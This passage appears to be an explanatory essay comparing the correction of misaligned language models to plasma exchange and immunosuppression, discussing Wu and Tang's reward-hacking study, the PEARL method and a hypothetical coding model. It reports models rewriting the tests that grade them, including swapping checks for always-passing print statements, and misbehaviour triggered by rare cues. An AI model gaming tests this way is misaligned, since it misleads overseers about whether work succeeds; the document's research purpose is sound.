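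Choosing the right checkpoint can be hard. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that judged their code. In the first ten steps or so, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions usually failed the new tests too. They then tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, but this earned little reward, so they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. A checkpoint from step 20 would have looked fairly honest, but further training on the same reward would have led to cheating again.

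Developers can also copy a model exactly, train the copies on different data and attribute any large difference to the data. Chance in training can still make two copies differ, so He and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three random seeds. Medical researchers have to compare different people, which can badly mislead them, as it did when a historical comparison made imlifidase look so effective. The rabbit experiments came closer to an exact control by measuring a second antibody in the same animal.

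Developers can often remove the driver, which is another advantage they have over doctors. A doctor cannot take the acetylcholine receptor out of a patient with myasthenia, because the muscles need it. Coeliac disease is one exception. Gluten provokes antibodies against one of the body's own enzymes, and these usually fade after the patient stops eating gluten. Correcting a faulty reward is more like a gluten-free diet than immunosuppression, because it removes the stimulus and leaves the ability to learn intact.

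A developer who releases a model's weights gives up this advantage and must rely on a removal that lasts without suppression. The effect of plasma exchange does not last on its own, because the treatment leaves the source of the antibodies intact. Removal from a model can change the source of the behaviour, though methods vary greatly in how thoroughly they do so.

He and colleagues developed PEARL to make correction last longer. They collected bad answers from the misaligned model and cut each one off at a random point. The model being corrected had to continue from there, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for recovering. The model also trained on ordinary prompts. After PEARL, the broadly misaligned model gave misaligned answers less than 2% of the time, even after training on 18,000 new examples of insecure code, compared with 14.8% after corrective fine-tuning.

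This is the best evidence against applying the lesson of plasma exchange to models unchanged, because removal alone held up while the harmful training continued. Removal alone worked less well against the habit of following planted hints. PEARL cut this cheating to 2.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, but retraining on 2,000 new examples raised it to 21.8%, compared with 35.5% after corrective fine-tuning. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, corrective fine-tuning resisted the same amount of retraining better than PEARL did.

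### When removal alone is enough

Plasma exchange without immunosuppression works well in Guillain-Barré syndrome because the immune response is already fading. The equivalent in a model is a single training fault, such as one bad batch of data, that a developer corrects before freezing the weights. Nothing then renews the behaviour, so removal should last.

Any harmful behaviour that the removal missed will also last in a frozen model for as long as people use it. In a patient, leftover antibody decays. If its half-life is three weeks, less than 2% of it remains 18 weeks after the patient stops producing it.

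Misalignment that remains after removal can be hard to find if it is conditional. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a cue, and the model misbehaves in 10% of those. A test of 800 typical conversations would then find no misbehaviour about 92% of the time. With ten million conversations a day, the model would misbehave about 1,000 times a day, and that number would not fall. Removal alone is therefore enough only if the original cause has ended, the weights stay frozen and, hardest to check, the tests cover the contexts in which the model learned the behaviour.

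### A coding model that cheats on tests

A hypothetical coding model cheats on 60% of its tasks by rewriting the tests. Cheating always earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns 0.3 on average because the model solves 30% of the problems. An edit lowers the cheating rate to 1%. The developer also has a checkpoint from before the model learned to cheat, when the rate was 0.1%.

The earlier rule for reinforcement learning, Δ*s* = η*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀), gives a rough prediction for each choice. Here *r*₁ is the reward for cheating and *r*₀ is the reward for honest work. The value of η is set so that the edited model takes 1,000 steps on the flawed reward to return to 60%.

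| Choice | Cheating at first | Cheating 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only | 1% | 1%, since no training takes place |
| Edit, then train on the flawed reward | 1% | 60% |
| Edit, then train on a corrected reward | 1% | 0.7% |
| Return to the checkpoint, then train on the flawed reward | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the developer only edits the model, the cheating rate should stay constant on the same kinds of task. It could still be much higher on tasks that resemble the original training, and waiting would not change that.

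If the developer edits the model and then resumes training on the flawed reward, cheating returns and rises to 89% after another 100 steps. How quickly it returns should depend on how much reward the model gets for honest work. Wu and Tang tested this by limiting how many correct answers could influence each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to cheating. When they used easier problems instead, one of the two models kept solving them honestly throughout, even though it could still rewrite the tests. This has no obvious parallel in patients, whose harmful B cells do not stop making antibodies when useful ones do well.

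Correcting the reward keeps cheating rare but hardly reduces it further. A model that cheats on one task in a hundred gets few chances to learn that cheating is no longer rewarded, so the predicted rate falls only from 1% to 0.7%. The edit removes existing cheating and the corrected reward suppresses its regrowth, much as plasma exchange removes antibodies and immunosuppression limits the production of new ones.

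Wu and Tang's results show how much the reward matters. After training with access to the tests, their two models cheated 99.9% and 78.9% of the time. Models trained without that access cheated only 2.5% and 1.9% of the time when the researchers later allowed it. Because these models had not first learned to cheat, the result is more direct evidence for correcting the reward early than for correcting it after an edit.

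They also tried to limit cheating while leaving the access in place. They found a direction in the activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts. Blocking it while the models wrote their practice answers left cheating at 72.3% and 53.4%. Lowering the reward for answers that scored high on the direction worked much better, at 24.9% and 15.1%. If *z* is how far an answer's score lies above the average for its group, in units of the spread, the method multiplies the reward by

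1 − α/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

and leaves answers below the average alone.

When Wu and Tang raised the strength α from 1 to 2, cheating in one model fell from 84.0% to 24.9%, probably because a successful cheat then earned less than an honest failure. A successful cheat earned 3.5, and an honest answer that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. With *z* = 1, the cheat still earns about 0.9 at α = 1, but it earns −1.6 at α = 2. A partial correction may achieve little if cheating still earns more than honest failure.

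Developers rarely know every flaw in a reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding models that copied published fixes from a project's version history or took working code from leftover copies of the program. The developers deleted these sources and restored the original test files before scoring. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports changes to the model's training data and programming tasks, but later checks repeatedly exposed more weaknesses. A developer who corrects one flaw should therefore expect to monitor for others, as doctors keep measuring an antibody after the last exchange.

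Returning to the checkpoint delays the problem longest, but this could mislead the developer. In the table, the model still looks honest after 1,000 steps on the flawed reward and reaches 60% only after about 9,200. If the developer also corrects the reward, the checkpoint is the safest of the four choices, though the model must then relearn the lost skills.

### Results that would refute the comparison

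Bartha argues that an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible but cannot confirm it, so these predictions need testing on models. A frozen model's weights stay the same because of how models work, so checking this would not show whether the comparison is useful. Testing the predictions about further training would be more informative, because they could turn out to be false.

A good test would use a model that cheats and an earlier checkpoint of it. Researchers would edit copies of the cheating model, then train them and copies of the checkpoint on both the flawed reward and a corrected one, using new problems and several random seeds. The central prediction is that edited copies trained on the flawed reward will go back to cheating. If several ordinary editing methods prevented this through long training, removal without suppression would be enough for models, and plasma exchange would be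 a poor guide. PEARL is a first result in that direction, but He and colleagues tested its durability with fine-tuning, not with a reward that still rewarded cheating.

If cheating returned just as fast under the corrected reward, the training signal would not be driving its return, and the strongest match in the table would fail. The comparison also predicts that an edited copy relearns cheating faster than a copy of the checkpoint, even when both start with the same cheating rate, because the edited copy's weights still hold part of what the model learned. If both relearned at the same speed, the edited weights would have kept no usable trace of the cheating, and the match with memory B cells would fail.
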